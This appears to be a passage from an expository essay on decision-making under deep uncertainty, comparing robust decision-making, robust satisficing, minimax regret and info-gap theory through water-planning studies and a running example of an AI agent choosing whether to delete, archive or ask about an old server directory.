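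This example will not persuade someone who cares only about limiting the worst case. People who find it convincing seem to want to judge an action by how many of the distributions it does well under, which is the idea behind robust satisficing.

### What "how many" means

The range from 1% to 5% contains infinitely many values, so the agent cannot count them and needs a measure, which assigns a size to each part of the range. Deleting is best below about 1.85%. That part makes up 21% of the range if the agent measures by length, and 38% if it gives the same size to every doubling of the chance, so that 1–2% counts as much as 2–4%.

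A measure like this looks very much like a probability over probabilities. That would be awkward for RDM's developers, who decline to assign precise probabilities to futures because the evidence is too poor. The evidence for assigning precise probabilities to probability distributions is surely no better.

An argument that Savage pressed makes the difficulty worse. Suppose the agent is 50% confident that its evidence supports a 1% chance of records and 50% confident that it supports 5%. If the agent would adopt whichever figure it learned was right, its own probability now has to be the average:

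0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 5% = 3%.

More generally, let *x* be any value that the right probability of a hypothesis H might have. If

P(H, given that the right probability of H is *x*) = *x*

for every *x*, then P(H) is the expected value of the right probability. The agent has a single probability after all and can go back to maximising expected utility.

The philosophers Brian Skyrms and Nils-Eric Sahlin answered Savage by arguing that the spread around the average may matter too. An agent undecided between probabilities of 1% and 5% is in a different position from one that is sure of 3%. Mogensen and Thorstad accept that this could make probabilities over probabilities useful in their own right, but the average still gives the agent a single probability.

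Savage's averaging may not apply here, because a probability distribution covers a list of possibilities of which exactly one is true, and a set of distributions need not be such a list. James Joyce, a philosopher who defends imprecise probabilities, argues that incomplete evidence calls for equally incomplete opinions. On his view, the right response to a short log of past directories may be the whole range from 1% to 5%, with no single correct figure within it. If 21% of the committee favours deleting, that doesn't mean there is a 21% chance that deleting is best, just as a party's share of the vote isn't the chance that its policies are right.

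Mogensen and Thorstad are not sure how many people this reply will persuade. RDM's developers often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that correct probabilities exist but nobody has found them. The measure may also appeal to people only because they unconsciously treat it as a probability. Even if the reply works, the agent still has to choose between 21% and 38%.

### Counting futures instead of distributions

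This reply fails when analysts count futures rather than distributions, as they usually do in RDM. Exactly one of the possible states on the server is the true one, so probabilities can be defined over them. Jonathan Rosenhead and two colleagues proposed an early robustness criterion for planners in 1972 and noted that it was closely related to Laplace's rule, which weights all states equally. Their criterion is equivalent to equal weighting if every acceptable outcome is worth 1 and every unacceptable outcome is worth 0.

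The result of counting states therefore depends on how people divide them. For example, the agent might count leftovers from a finished project and leftovers from a cancelled one as separate states, even though the payoffs are the same in both. Deleting is then best in two of the four states, while archiving and asking are each best in one. Under the domain criterion, this breaks the three-way tie, and the agent deletes the directory.

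The result under equal weighting is harder to reverse. If the agent lists *n* kinds of leftovers, the payoffs for deleting add up to 10*n* − 105 and those for archiving to 8*n* + 8. Deleting first has the higher total when *n* reaches 57, at 465 to 464. A person is unlikely to write out 57 kinds of leftovers by hand, but a program that generated futures by varying project names and dates could easily produce them.

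Counting distributions over the states does not remove the problem. With three states, asking was best in 37.5% of all distributions and archiving in about 62%. If the agent splits the leftovers state in two and weights every distribution over the four states equally, asking is best in only about 19% and archiving in 80%.

Robust satisficing with a fixed standard does better in this example. At a standard of 5, asking succeeds in every state where archiving does, and archiving succeeds in every state where deleting does. The agent therefore needs no measure over the states to rank the three options, and dividing the states more finely cannot reverse the ranking.

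But the states in which one action succeeds do not always include all those in which the other does. Suppose the agent, like many RDM analysts, counts the states in which an action's regret is small, here at most 2. Archiving qualifies in the leftovers and only-copy states, and asking qualifies in the monthly-job and only-copy states, so they tie. If the agent splits the leftovers state in two, archiving wins by three states to two, but if it splits the monthly-job state instead, asking wins by the same margin.

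Gustafsson considers a principled way to draw up the list: treating two states as different only if some possible action has different outcomes in them. If only the actions available to the agent now count as possible, the two kinds of leftovers merge, because deleting, archiving and asking each have the same outcome in both. But the list of states would then change with the agent's options, which he wants to avoid. If all conceivable actions count, a bet on which project the files came from is enough to separate the two kinds, and Gustafsson expects that the number of states would probably explode. The more recent *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) lets states belong to the list by degree. An agent could use this to give far-fetched states less weight, but somebody would have to supply the degrees.

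RDM analysts can avoid much of this trouble by using the runs only to find out *where* a plan fails. The water plan's weakness in dry futures does not depend on how many dry futures RAND simulated. But someone who picks a plan because it fails in the fewest of 200 futures is in effect using the method that generated those futures as a probability distribution.

### Stopping a search and settling for less

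Even if the agent has an acceptable way of counting futures, it could count those in which an action is best, as the domain criterion does. Defenders of robust satisficing therefore need a reason to count the futures in which an action is good enough instead.

Herbert Simon proposed satisficing because searching takes effort, so a satisficer in his sense looks at options one at a time and stops at the first that meets the aspiration level. Mogensen and Thorstad think similar considerations can justify parts of RDM, such as using 1,611 futures in the tax and subsidy study instead of an unmanageably large number. Those considerations do not justify RDM's rule for choosing. The agent on the server already has its three actions, and finding the best one in each column takes no extra effort.

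The philosopher Michael Slote defended settling for less even when something better is just as easy to get. He argued that someone selling a house can reasonably accept a good price even if they would prefer a higher one and could get it with no more trouble. In another example, a dying man in a fairy tale is granted a wish and asks for his family to be comfortably off, though he could have asked for them to be richer.

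Robust satisficing resembles Slote's version more than Simon's, because it compares options the agent already knows about. It therefore raises the same suspicion, that it permits *dominated* actions. An action is dominated if some alternative is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. Suppose the agent can use a second archive that yields 7, 1 and 6, compared with 8, 2 and 6 for the original. At a standard of 6, both succeed in the same two states, so counting successes ranks them equally even though the second is dominated. Avoiding dominated actions is the one principle on which Manski finds a consensus among decision theorists.

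Mogensen and Thorstad reply that robust satisficing could be necessary for a rational choice without being sufficient. The agent would find the actions that meet the standard in the most scenarios and then discard any that are dominated. This repair is enough because a dominating action meets the standard in every scenario where the action it dominates does, so a dominated action can at most tie for the most successes.

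### An election among distributions

The repair makes satisficing harmless but gives no reason to prefer it. Mogensen and Thorstad take a reason from voting theory. If we treat each distribution in the set as a voter, the domain criterion is *plurality voting*, in which everyone votes for one favourite, while robust satisficing is *approval voting*, in which everyone votes for all the options they find acceptable.

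Plurality voting can split a majority. In one example, 60% of voters prefer a carbon tax combined with a subsidy and 40% prefer a tax alone, so the combination wins. Adding a second combination with a more generous subsidy splits the 60% evenly, and the tax alone wins with 40%, even though 60% of voters still prefer either combination to it. Under approval voting, most people who accept one combination would presumably accept the other, so the tax would not benefit from the split.

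The same thing can happen on the server if the agent can choose between two archives with almost identical payoffs, each slightly better than the other under half of the distributions that favour archiving.

| | Best, with one archive | Best, with two archives | Expected payoff of at least 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Delete** | 0.4% | 0.4% | 1% |
| **First archive** | 62% | 31% | 33% |
| **Second archive** | not available | 31% | 33% |
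| **Ask** | 37.5% | 37.5% | 0% |

Under the domain criterion, adding a second archive to the options makes the agent ask the owner instead of archiving the directory, but under approval voting with a standard of 6, it still archives the directory. Mogensen and Thorstad consider this protection against the effect of added options especially important because the list of options is largely arbitrary. Any policy can be divided into many slightly different ways of carrying it out.

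Mogensen and Thorstad express the protection against vote splitting as a condition named after the economist Amartya Sen, which requires that an option that wins from a menu still win when other options are removed. Approval voting satisfies this condition only if the voters' standards do not depend on the menu. If each voter approved only of its favourite, approval voting would become plurality voting and the majority would split again. They therefore recommend *fixed threshold* robust satisficing, which uses an absolute standard, such as a certain level of national income per person.

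This is a good argument against the domain criterion but a weaker one for satisficing. As Mogensen and Thorstad acknowledge, approval voting may be better than plurality voting but worse than some method with no threshold. One such method compares the options in pairs. On the server with one archive, archiving is better than asking under 62.5% of the distributions and better than deleting under nearly all of them, so it wins both comparisons. Approval voting with a standard of 5 selects asking, because asking meets that standard under every distribution.

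Each voter could instead score every action by its expected payoff. Averaging the scores gives the expected payoff under the average distribution, which is a Bayesian calculation, and here it favours archiving by 5.3 to 5. Approval voting records only whether each score reaches the standard. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that discarding the rest can make sense when the model may not capture reality, even for someone who ultimately cares about welfare. That seems a fair reason to distrust the difference between 5.3 and 5, but a much weaker reason to ignore the difference between narrowly missing a standard and losing the only copy of some records.

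### Where the standard comes from

A threshold keeps the choice between two options from depending on what else is available only while the threshold stays fixed. *Decision support for sustainable forest harvest planning using multi-scenario multiobjective robust optimization* (2024) calculates the percentage of scenarios in which each solution meets a minimum set by the decision-maker. The paper calls this the domain criterion, although it is robust satisficing in the sense used here. The decision-maker can raise or lower the minimum after seeing what is feasible, which is practical but lets the available options influence the standard. If a new option shows that a payoff of 9 is attainable, an operator might raise the standard from 6 to 9, and the agent would switch from archiving to deleting. A standard set independently of the options, such as a legal limit, does not have this problem.

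RDM's developers usually define "good enough" as having small regret, and leave users to decide what counts as small. They argue that this suits decision-makers who do not want their choice to look foolish in hindsight. Mogensen and Thorstad think it matters much more that an option's regret depends on which other options are available. They also argue that regret is a poor measure of catastrophes. If runaway warming made the planet uninhabitable and nothing could have prevented it, every policy would have zero regret despite the catastrophe.

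The failing disk is a small example of this. An operator who took the agent's low regret there to mean "good enough" would be badly misled. Under a fixed standard, every action fails in that state, so the state doesn't affect the choice between them, but the results still show it as a failure.

### How an unwanted option changes the choice

Under minimax regret, listing a state twice doesn't change the choice, but adding or removing an action can. Suppose the agent could also run an old script it finds in the directory. If the monthly job uses the files, the script finishes the month's work early and is worth 12. In the other two states, it overwrites live data and is worth −100. Adding this action raises the best payoff in the monthly-job column from 5 to 12, so the other actions' regrets in that column rise by 7.

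| Regret | Leftovers | Monthly job | Only copy | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Delete** | 0 | 17 | 106 | 106 |
| **Archive** | 2 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| **Ask** | 5 | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| **Run the script** | 110 | 0 | 106 | 110 |

The agent would have archived the directory before it found the script, but now it asks. Running the script has the largest regret, so the agent would never do it, yet adding that option changed its choice between the other two. Counting the states in which an option's regret is small has the same weakness. If "small" means at most 7, archiving and asking both had small regrets in all three states before the agent found the script, and now only asking does.

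The effect can be much more dangerous. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) proves that any decision with the lowest cost in some scenario can become the minimax-regret choice if somebody adds a suitable option. Deleting qualifies because it is the best action in the leftovers state. If somebody adds an action worth 116 in that state and −1,000 in the others, the largest regret becomes 106 for deleting, 108 for archiving and 111 for asking, so the agent deletes the directory. Somebody who can add options to an agent's menu, even terrible ones, could therefore steer it towards recklessness.

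A new action can change the choice among the existing ones only if it beats all of them in at least one state of the original table, since otherwise no best payoff changes. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) states this weaker protection as an axiom, under which options that are never strictly optimal cannot affect the choice among the rest. A dominated option cannot affect the choice for the same reason. According to *Maximin Safety* (2015), minimax regret is therefore incompatible with the decoy effect, in which a clearly inferior product makes a similar but better one more attractive.

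Theorists disagree about how much the remaining dependence matters. The statistician Herman Chernoff objected in 1954 that an undesirable strategy should not affect the choice among the others. Manski's *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) notes that Chernoff gave no further argument, and replies that the dependence never leads anyone to choose a dominated option. This is true on the server, where neither archiving nor asking is dominated. But deleting is not dominated either, so the reply does little to reassure an operator who has to trust the agent with an open-ended menu.

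Manski also has a positive reason to use regret, which is that it encourages people to diversify. He considers a planner who can divide a population between two treatments, and his formula applies equally well to an agent storing thousands of files on two unfamiliar services. Suppose service A will keep between 50% and 90% of its files intact, and service B between 40% and 95%. Under maximin, the agent sends everything to A, whose lower limit is higher. Under minimax regret, it sends a share of

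(95 − 50) / [(95 − 50) + (90 − 40)] ≈ 47%

to B and the rest to A. Its largest possible regret is then about 24 percentage points, compared with 45 if it had used only A.

This dispute gives the Bayesian view some support. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* also shows that irrelevant options can affect the choices of any rule based on regrets, unless the rule amounts to minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities. An agent that wants to use regrets without this problem needs the probabilities it was trying to avoid. The result does not apply to fixed threshold satisficing, which does not use regrets, but when satisficing counts states it weights them equally, which is also a choice of probabilities.

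### A useful procedure instead of a standard of rationality

Thorstad has since proposed a less ambitious way to understand RDM. His *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics* distinguishes a criterion of rightness, which defines what makes a decision correct, from a decision procedure, which people follow to make a decision. His example is London, which needs to know how high to build a flood wall that will last until 2100, when climate models give no reliable local forecast for that date. RDM might help the city choose a height without defining what the right height is.

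Thorstad classifies RDM as a heuristic, like Simon's satisficing, because it deliberately neglects some information and pays close attention to how people search for options and revise their models. Most heuristics researchers have studied in institutions are narrow. Cisco, for instance, had a rule of buying only firms with 75 or fewer employees, at least 75% of them engineers. Thorstad thinks RDM applies much more widely. He argues that it suits institutions because they can deliberate at length, often face high stakes and have to explain their decisions.

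On this view, Savage's argument matters much less. A shortcut that implicitly weights futures equally may still work well, as a rule of thumb can be useful without being true. But then robust satisficing has to be justified by its results, and Mogensen and Thorstad turned to abstract argument because they lacked results for plans that take a century to play out. Results are easier to get for an agent clearing disk space, because its operator can usually find out within weeks or months whether anyone needed the files.

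## What comparisons and user studies have found

Researchers have applied both RDM and info-gap theory to the same problems in climate policy and water supply to see whether the methods lead to different choices. They scored every plan in a simulation, so their studies can show how much the choice of method matters but not which method leads to better decisions in the world.

### Two methods and one climate model

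In *Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty* (2012), Hall, Lempert and colleagues used each method to evaluate alternative paths for greenhouse gas emissions. Hall had published work using info-gap theory and Lempert had helped to develop RDM, so the team had experience with both methods.

The model was a modified version of DICE, which simulates the world economy and climate together. It allows for a costly collapse of the Atlantic currents that carry warm water north. The collapse begins if carbon dioxide in the atmosphere passes an unknown threshold, which policymakers may learn more about over time. McInerney, Lempert and Keller (2012) had used a similar model in *What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?* to study the effects of different decision criteria. A 2011 draft, which Sniedovich discusses in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision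 theory*, compared four strategies across 2,662 futures, each a combination of values for four uncertain inputs.

Hall and colleagues found that the two methods led to "similar but not identical policy recommendations". They identify three differences between the methods.

- **The order of the analysis.** An info-gap analyst works outwards from an estimate, while an RDM analyst runs every strategy in every future first.
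- **Losses and gains.** Info-gap theory treats failures and windfalls separately, while regret, which RDM analysts often use, puts losses and missed gains on the same scale. On the server, asking the owner about leftovers is a complete success under info-gap theory with a requirement of 5, despite its regret.
- **Imprecise probabilities.** RDM analysts usually bring these in at the end, as thresholds for switching strategies. An info-gap analyst can treat an estimated probability as one more quantity that might be wrong, and calculate how large an error the decision can tolerate.

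Similar recommendations are somewhat reassuring to a policymaker who doesn't know which method to trust. But both methods used the same simulation, so their agreement is no evidence that the simulation is right. If DICE misrepresents how the economy responds to a collapse of the currents, both sets of recommendations are based on the same mistake.

It is also hard to say what agreement between the methods would mean. The draft stated that neither method strictly ranks the options and that both summarise trade-offs for people to judge. Sniedovich objects that info-gap theory clearly does rank them, and quotes Ben-Haim's instruction to choose the most robust policy among those that are good enough. Both descriptions are partly right, because info-gap theory gives a definite ranking for each requirement, but that ranking can reverse when the requirement changes. Whether info-gap theory agrees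 with RDM may therefore depend on which requirement the analyst sets.

Sniedovich's other objection is more practical. Four strategies and 2,662 futures produce only 10,648 results, which fit in a spreadsheet. He asks why anyone would work outwards from an estimate and stop at the first failure when they could easily examine every result. He also asked for the function that produced the payoffs and learned that they came from a computer program described elsewhere, so he could not check the results.

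Starting from the estimate could still make sense if the truth is probably close to it. Hall had openly assumed this in earlier work. A 2009 paper by Hall and Harvey assumed that values become "increasingly unlikely as they diverge" from the estimate, and a 2010 paper by Hine and Hall assumed that the truth clusters around it to some extent. Hayes and colleagues wanted users of info-gap theory to defend assumptions of this kind. Sniedovich could find neither assumption in the 2011 draft. Without one, the info-gap analysis seems to add only a simpler way to summarise a complete table of results.

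### Where to look for failures in a water system

The other direct comparison, by Matrosov, Woods and Harou in 2013, was about water supply. RDM and info-gap theory led to different "best" solutions in that study, according to *Comparison of Robust Optimization and Info-Gap Methods for Water Resource Management* by Roach, Kapelan and colleagues.

Such comparisons are difficult partly because an analyst using info-gap must decide which futures to examine when several things are uncertain. Matrosov and colleagues represented changes in river flow with monthly factors, which they moved away from their median values in regular steps. But if an analyst increases every uncertainty in proportion, many combinations are never tested. The same problem can arise in testing the agent's 60-day plan for the old directory. If the agent started from day 10 for both the owner's answer and the next use of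 the files, and added ten days to each at every step, it would test only ten of the 100 futures. It would find the failure on day 70, when the copy has gone and the owner has still not answered, but it could easily miss all four futures in which a fault destroys the archive.

Roach and colleagues tried to avoid this problem in a study of Sussex North, a region of south-east England with a serious water shortage. They compared info-gap theory with robust optimisation rather than with RDM. Their robust optimisation is a computer search for low-cost plans that succeed in a large share of scenarios. Long and colleagues use the same term for a worst-case method. Roach and colleagues' version is a useful stand-in for the part of RDM that counts the futures in which a plan succeeds, but it leaves out the search for what the failures have in common.

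The researchers simulated the region's water system day by day for 50 years. They combined 72 scenarios for river flow with four for demand, making 288 in all. A plan could include a new reservoir, a scheme to reuse treated waste water, pipelines and several other projects, each starting in one of five decades. They scored each plan by multiplying the share of days with a water deficit by the total size of the deficits. Over the previous 50 years, the region had 20 such days out of 18,263 and a total deficit of 388 million litres, which gives a score of about 0.425. Customers had found that acceptable, so a plan succeeded in a scenario if its score was no higher.

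For robust optimisation, an algorithm varied and recombined plans over 500 generations, testing each in all 288 scenarios. For info-gap theory, the researchers generated 28,000 plans at random. They ranked the scenarios by severity and tested each plan from the median outwards, moving to neighbouring scenarios for as long as the plan kept succeeding. A plan's robustness was the number of successful scenarios it reached. This measure is more forgiving than standard info-gap robustness, because a failure in one direction does not stop the search in the others.

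Even so, the info-gap plans cost more at every level of robustness. A simplified case with only five scenarios shows why.

| | Mildest | Mild | Median | Severe | Most severe | Info-gap count | Full count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Build nothing** | works | works | fails | fails | fails | 0 | 2 |
| **Cheap plan** | works | works | works | fails | works | 3 | 4 |
| **Expensive plan** | works | works | works | works | works | 5 | 5 |

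A planner who wants success in at least four scenarios can choose the cheap plan under the full count but needs the expensive one under info-gap theory. The info-gap search stops at the severe scenario, where the cheap plan fails, so it never reaches the most severe one, where that plan would have worked.

A plan can fail in one scenario and succeed in a worse one because Roach and colleagues ranked the river-flow scenarios by how badly the existing system coped with them, and new projects can change that order. Suppose one scenario has its worst shortage early and another has a worse shortage later. A plan that adds most of its water later may fail in the first and succeed in the second. The bug in the overnight program had a similar effect, but in the Sussex North model, which represents a real system, the effect occurred without a bug.

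The info-gap plans cost more but were not necessarily wasteful. A plan's info-gap count can never be higher than its full count, because the info-gap search counts only the successes it can reach. If both searches are thorough, info-gap theory therefore cannot find a cheaper plan for the same score. Doing nothing scored 0% because the existing system failed in the median scenario, regardless of how it might have performed in milder ones, and the first 2% of robustness cost more than £60 million. Some of the expensive plans may also have worked in scenarios that were not counted in their scores.

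The methods led to different construction projects, at least among plans with a robustness above 60%. Plans from both always included a new extraction point on the River Arun, with a small reservoir, and a pipeline to refill an existing reservoir in winter. The info-gap plans regularly started with a large new reservoir, while the robust optimisation plans more often started with the cheaper waste-water scheme and added other sources later, as shortages became more frequent. The regional water company's plan contained several of the same projects but added less water in the early years than the plans from either method.

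Roach and colleagues also repeated the info-gap analysis from a milder scenario and a more severe one to test how much the results depended on the starting point. The best plans changed little. The main differences were in plans with a robustness below 50%, where the milder starting point made cheaper plans easier to find. A plan that succeeds across most of the range will usually cover all three starting points, so its score depends less on the initial guess. This weakens Sniedovich's objection for highly robust plans, though Roach and colleagues expect the starting point to matter more when the range of uncertainty is larger.

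All 288 scenarios share some assumptions that neither method tested. The climate projections use a single, medium path for greenhouse gas emissions. Supplies of groundwater and imported water stay constant for 50 years, as do the costs of running each project. A plan that succeeds in every scenario could still fail if the groundwater declines.

### Disagreement built into the measures

The results from Sussex North depended on both the plans and the scenarios that counted towards robustness. To make such differences easier to trace, Herman, Reed and colleagues (2015), in *How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?*, classify robustness methods, including RDM and info-gap theory, by four choices: how analysts find the options, sample possible futures, measure robustness and identify the uncertainties that matter most. Roach and colleagues report that Herman and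 colleagues found that measures from different methods ranked the same solutions differently.

This classification helps because two methods can disagree for reasons unrelated to how they define robustness. In Sussex North, robust optimisation found several plans that were not among the 28,000 in the info-gap analysis. Roach and colleagues think this had little effect on their results because there were relatively few projects to combine, but they expect it to matter more in a larger problem. Someone who saw only the final plans could easily attribute a difference to a cautious decision rule when it was caused by a poor search.

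The choices can also interact, since the measure can determine whether a difference in sampling matters. In the server case, dividing the states more finely could change which action the agent picked when it counted states with small regret, but not when it counted states that met a fixed standard of 5. To understand why two cautious agents behave differently, an operator would have to compare all four choices, and could start by giving both agents the same list of actions and futures.

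### Whether people decide better

No one had to make a decision in these simulations, but RDM's developers care most about how their method helps people deliberate. Two methods that produce the same ranking could affect a meeting of water managers quite differently if one makes it easier to see why a plan fails.

Budescu and colleagues (2013), Parker and colleagues (2015) and Gong and colleagues (2017) have evaluated RDM-style aids with human users. What such an evaluation can establish depends on what the researchers measure. For example, researchers could ask operators to choose a plan for the old directory and show half of them the results of the 100 simulated futures. They could then test whether those operators are better at explaining that the plan fails when both dates fall after day 60, or ask whether they found the results useful. Neither measure would show whether the operators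 chose a plan that saves more files.

To measure that, the researchers would have to decide which futures the operators face. If they draw the futures evenly from the same 100 they showed to half the operators, anyone who picks the plan that fails least often is almost guaranteed to do well. If they draw mostly from cases where the owner answers quickly, an operator who trusts a simple forecast may do just as well with less effort. A fairer test would include some futures that the aid did not contain, since planners outside the laboratory also face such futures.

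Evidence from real projects is limited. A 2021 review by Stanton and Roelich, as reported in Oxera's *Adaptive planning for pathways through uncertainty*, found only 37 case studies of methods for deep uncertainty in infrastructure planning. About half used RDM, and 76% were about water. But 80% of the 37 only demonstrated what a method could do, leaving about seven that reported its use in an actual decision.

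Even when a method is used for a real decision, it may remain unclear whether the decision was good. The improvements RAND found for the Inland Empire water plan were all in simulated futures. The region will experience only one future, and nobody will see how the original plan would have done in it. The Sussex North plans run for 50 years. The long-run results of decisions made with either method are therefore largely unobserved, and a single success or failure would be weak evidence about the method.

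An AI agent's tasks are often short enough to repeat. An operator could copy a server, let the agent clear space under one rule, then restore the copy and try another rule, checking each time whether the agent deleted anything that mattered. Rare disasters would still take many trials to detect. If a rule leads the agent to destroy important records in 2% of tasks, an operator who runs 50 independent tasks has about a 36% chance of seeing no losses. With 200 tasks, that chance falls below 2%.

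## Letting unfamiliarity set how much robustness to demand

Before an operator can run such trials, somebody has to write a rule for when the agent should be cautious. Lempert and three colleagues, who helped develop RDM, wrote in *A General, Analytic Method for Generating Robust Strategies and Narrative Scenarios* (2006) that analysts should look for the optimal strategy when risks are well defined. When uncertainties are deep, they wrote, "robustness may be preferable to optimality" (quoted in Mogensen and Thorstad).

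An agent could follow this advice by using its novelty score to judge how deep the uncertainty is. The score is only a stand-in, because people can be deeply uncertain about familiar things, such as next year's share prices. But an agent can compute the score without knowing any probabilities.

### A switch or a gradual rule

In the simplest version, the agent trusts its estimate and takes the action with the highest predicted payoff when the novelty score is below a threshold of, say, 0.5, and switches to maximin above it.

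In the version of the server example with a single unknown, *u*, deleting is worth 15 − 5*u*, archiving is worth 9 − *u* and asking is worth 5. The agent estimates that *u* is 1, so below the threshold it deletes the directory. Above the threshold it asks the owner, because *u* has no upper limit and only asking has a guaranteed value. The agent never archives, although archiving is a good choice over a wide range of errors. It also switches from its most reckless action to its most careful one when the novelty score rises from 0.49 to 0.51. Any real novelty score will contain some noise, so the agent could treat two nearly identical servers in opposite ways.

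However, a switch is easy to check, because the operator has only two modes to test and can see from a log which one was active. If the score can only separate servers the agent has worked on from those it hasn't, a finer rule would mostly add false precision.

A gradual rule can use the sets U(*h*) from info-gap theory. The novelty score determines the horizon of uncertainty, *h*, and the agent chooses the action with the highest worst-case payoff in U(*h*). The worst-case payoffs are 10 − 5*h* for deleting, 8 − *h* for archiving and 5 for asking.

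| Horizon | Delete | Archive | Ask | Choice | Payoff given up if the estimate was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 5 | Delete | 0 |
| 0.4 | 8 | 7.6 | 5 | Delete | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 7 | 5 | Archive | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 6 | 5 | Archive | 2 |
| 4 | −10 | 4 | 5 | Ask | 5 |

The agent deletes the directory if *h* is below 0.5, archives it if *h* is between 0.5 and 3, and asks if *h* is above 3. Compared with deleting, archiving gives up 2 points and asking gives up 5.

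The final step, from archiving to asking, is sometimes a poor trade-off. At a horizon of 4, asking guarantees only 1 point more than archiving but scores 3 points less if the estimate was right. The agent still asks because it considers only the least favourable value in the set. Archiving instead of deleting at a horizon of 2 is a much better trade-off, since it gives up 2 points to raise the guarantee by 6.

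Under this rule, the agent chooses the action that can meet the highest payoff requirement with the robustness needed in its situation, so an operator can no longer push it into deleting the directory by insisting on a payoff of 9.

The rule is only as gradual as the agent's options allow. If the agent couldn't archive, it would switch directly from deleting to asking at a horizon of 1.

### Turning a score into a distance

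Someone has to choose a formula to convert a novelty score between 0 and 1 into a distance, and reasonable-looking formulas produce agents that behave very differently.

| Horizon for a score of *n* | Deletes below | Asks above | Action at a score of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *n* | 0.5 | never | Delete |
| 4*n* | 0.125 | 0.75 | Archive |
| 10*n* | 0.05 | 0.3 | Ask |
| *n* / (1 − *n*) | 0.33 | 0.75 | Archive |

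With the last formula, the horizon grows without limit as the score approaches 1, so in completely strange surroundings the agent would trust only actions whose payoffs don't depend on its estimate. This fits total unfamiliarity better than a formula that stops at 4 or 10, but small errors in a high score change the horizon a lot. The horizon is 9 at a score of 0.9 and 19 at 0.95.

A designer who doubts that the score is so precise could use a few broad levels. Mogensen and Thorstad note that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reports its confidence on five levels: very low, low, medium, high and very high. An agent could use horizons of 0.2, 1, 2, 4 and 10 for these levels, from very high confidence down to very low. It would delete the directory at very high confidence, archive it at high or medium, and ask at low or very low.

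A single score also doesn't show where the unfamiliarity lies. Walker and colleagues distinguish between uncertainty about what a model should include, about its equations, about its parameters and about its input data. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that people can be quite sure of some of these and very unsure of others. For example, an agent may know the operating system well but know nothing about the team that owns the files.

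Info-gap theory can represent this. In his lecture notes, Ben-Haim multiplies the horizon by an *envelope*, a function that is larger where the engineer knows less. If the engineer suspects a hidden load on the left half of a beam, the envelope is 1 on the left and 0 on the right.

The agent could do the same with the archive. Let *w* be the number of points lost to faults in the archive, with an estimate of 0. If the agent has used this archive for years, it can set the envelope for *w* to 0, and archiving still guarantees 8 − *h*. If the archive is as unfamiliar as the directory, the envelope is 1 and the guarantee falls to 8 − 2*h*. The agent then asks at any horizon above 1.5 instead of 3. It also keeps deleting until the horizon reaches about 0.67, because archiving guarantees less.

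### What the rule concedes to info-gap's critics

Once the novelty score has fixed *h*, the agent is using maximin over a set that somebody chose. Sniedovich had to replace the payoffs with a special score to show that info-gap robustness is a form of maximin. This rule is maximin without that replacement, so anyone who adopts it should accept that the formal charge applies.

They also give up one of Ben-Haim's main defences, that the analyst doesn't need to know how large the error could be. A designer who converts novelty into a horizon claims to know something about its possible size.

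In exchange, the designer can answer part of the practical criticism. Sniedovich's *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* sums up the theory's advice as "Ignore the severity of the uncertainty." With a fixed requirement of 8, the agent follows that advice, deleting the directory whether its estimate comes from a year of logs or from a rumour. Under the gradual rule, it would delete the directory given the logs but archive or ask given the rumour, provided its novelty score is higher when its estimates are worse.

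An operator can test that condition. For each finished task, the operator would record the novelty score, the agent's estimate of *u* and the actual value of *u* found later. Suppose that in 190 of 200 tasks with scores between 0.2 and 0.3, the error was smaller than 1.5. A horizon of 1.5 would then have covered 95% of the errors. If tasks with scores between 0.6 and 0.7 had errors of the same size, the score would measure unfamiliarity but not how wrong the estimates were, and there would be no reason to let it control the agent's caution.

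This test has two problems. The agent's choices affect what the operator can learn, since an owner who replies "delete it" may never say how much depended on the files. More seriously, the highest scores will have the fewest cases, so the operator would have to extrapolate from moderately unfamiliar servers to extremely unfamiliar ones, where the rule matters most.

Even a well-calibrated distance may measure the wrong kind of error. *Distributionally Robust Optimization is a Multi-Objective Problem* (2025) makes this point about methods that choose the decision with the best worst-case expected result over a set of probability distributions. A set that protects a decision against errors at one end of a distribution can leave it less robust to errors at the other end. If the real danger on the server is a faulty archive and the agent's sets allow only for errors in *u*, a larger horizon moves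 the agent from deleting to archiving, which exposes it to those faults.

The paper also suggests choosing the size of the set by plotting each decision's expected loss against its sensitivity to error. On the server, switching from deleting to archiving lowers the predicted payoff by 2 points and the loss per unit of error by 4, so it is worthwhile if the horizon *h* is above 2/4, or 0.5. Switching from archiving to asking lowers the predicted payoff by 3 points and the loss per unit of error by 1, so it is worthwhile if *h* is above 3. An operator who has no idea whether *h* should be 2 or 4 may still have an opinion about whether removing the remaining sensitivity is worth a sure loss of 3 points.

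### Relying on confidence instead of distance

Lempert and Collins (2007), in *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, made the choice depend on how much people trust their best estimate. They imagined a village beside a clear lake. The villagers want economic development, which will add pollution. If the pollution passes an unknown level, the lake may suddenly turn cloudy and stay that way.

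Lempert and Collins used a simple simulation of a village's decision to compare maximising expected utility, following the precautionary principle and three versions of robust decision-making. In the robust versions, the village could trade some of its best possible result for less sensitivity to its assumptions, look for a plan that is satisfactory in many futures, or keep its options open. All three favoured similar plans. Lempert and Collins concluded that these methods capture the spirit of the precautionary principle and avoid some of its shortcomings. They also found that a robust plan may be preferable to the optimal one when the uncertainty is deep enough and there are enough different plans to choose from.

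The second condition also matters for agents. Removing the archive from the server left the agent with no option between its boldest and most careful actions. Such an agent may benefit more from a reversible option than from a better novelty score.

To make the trade between performance and sensitivity, Lempert and Collins gave each plan a score:

*z* × (expected regret under the best estimate) + (1 − *z*) × (expected regret in the worst case).

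The villagers choose the plan with the lowest score. *z* is their confidence, from 0 to 1, that their best-estimate distribution is right. They rank plans by expected utility at *z* = 1 and by the worst case alone at *z* = 0.

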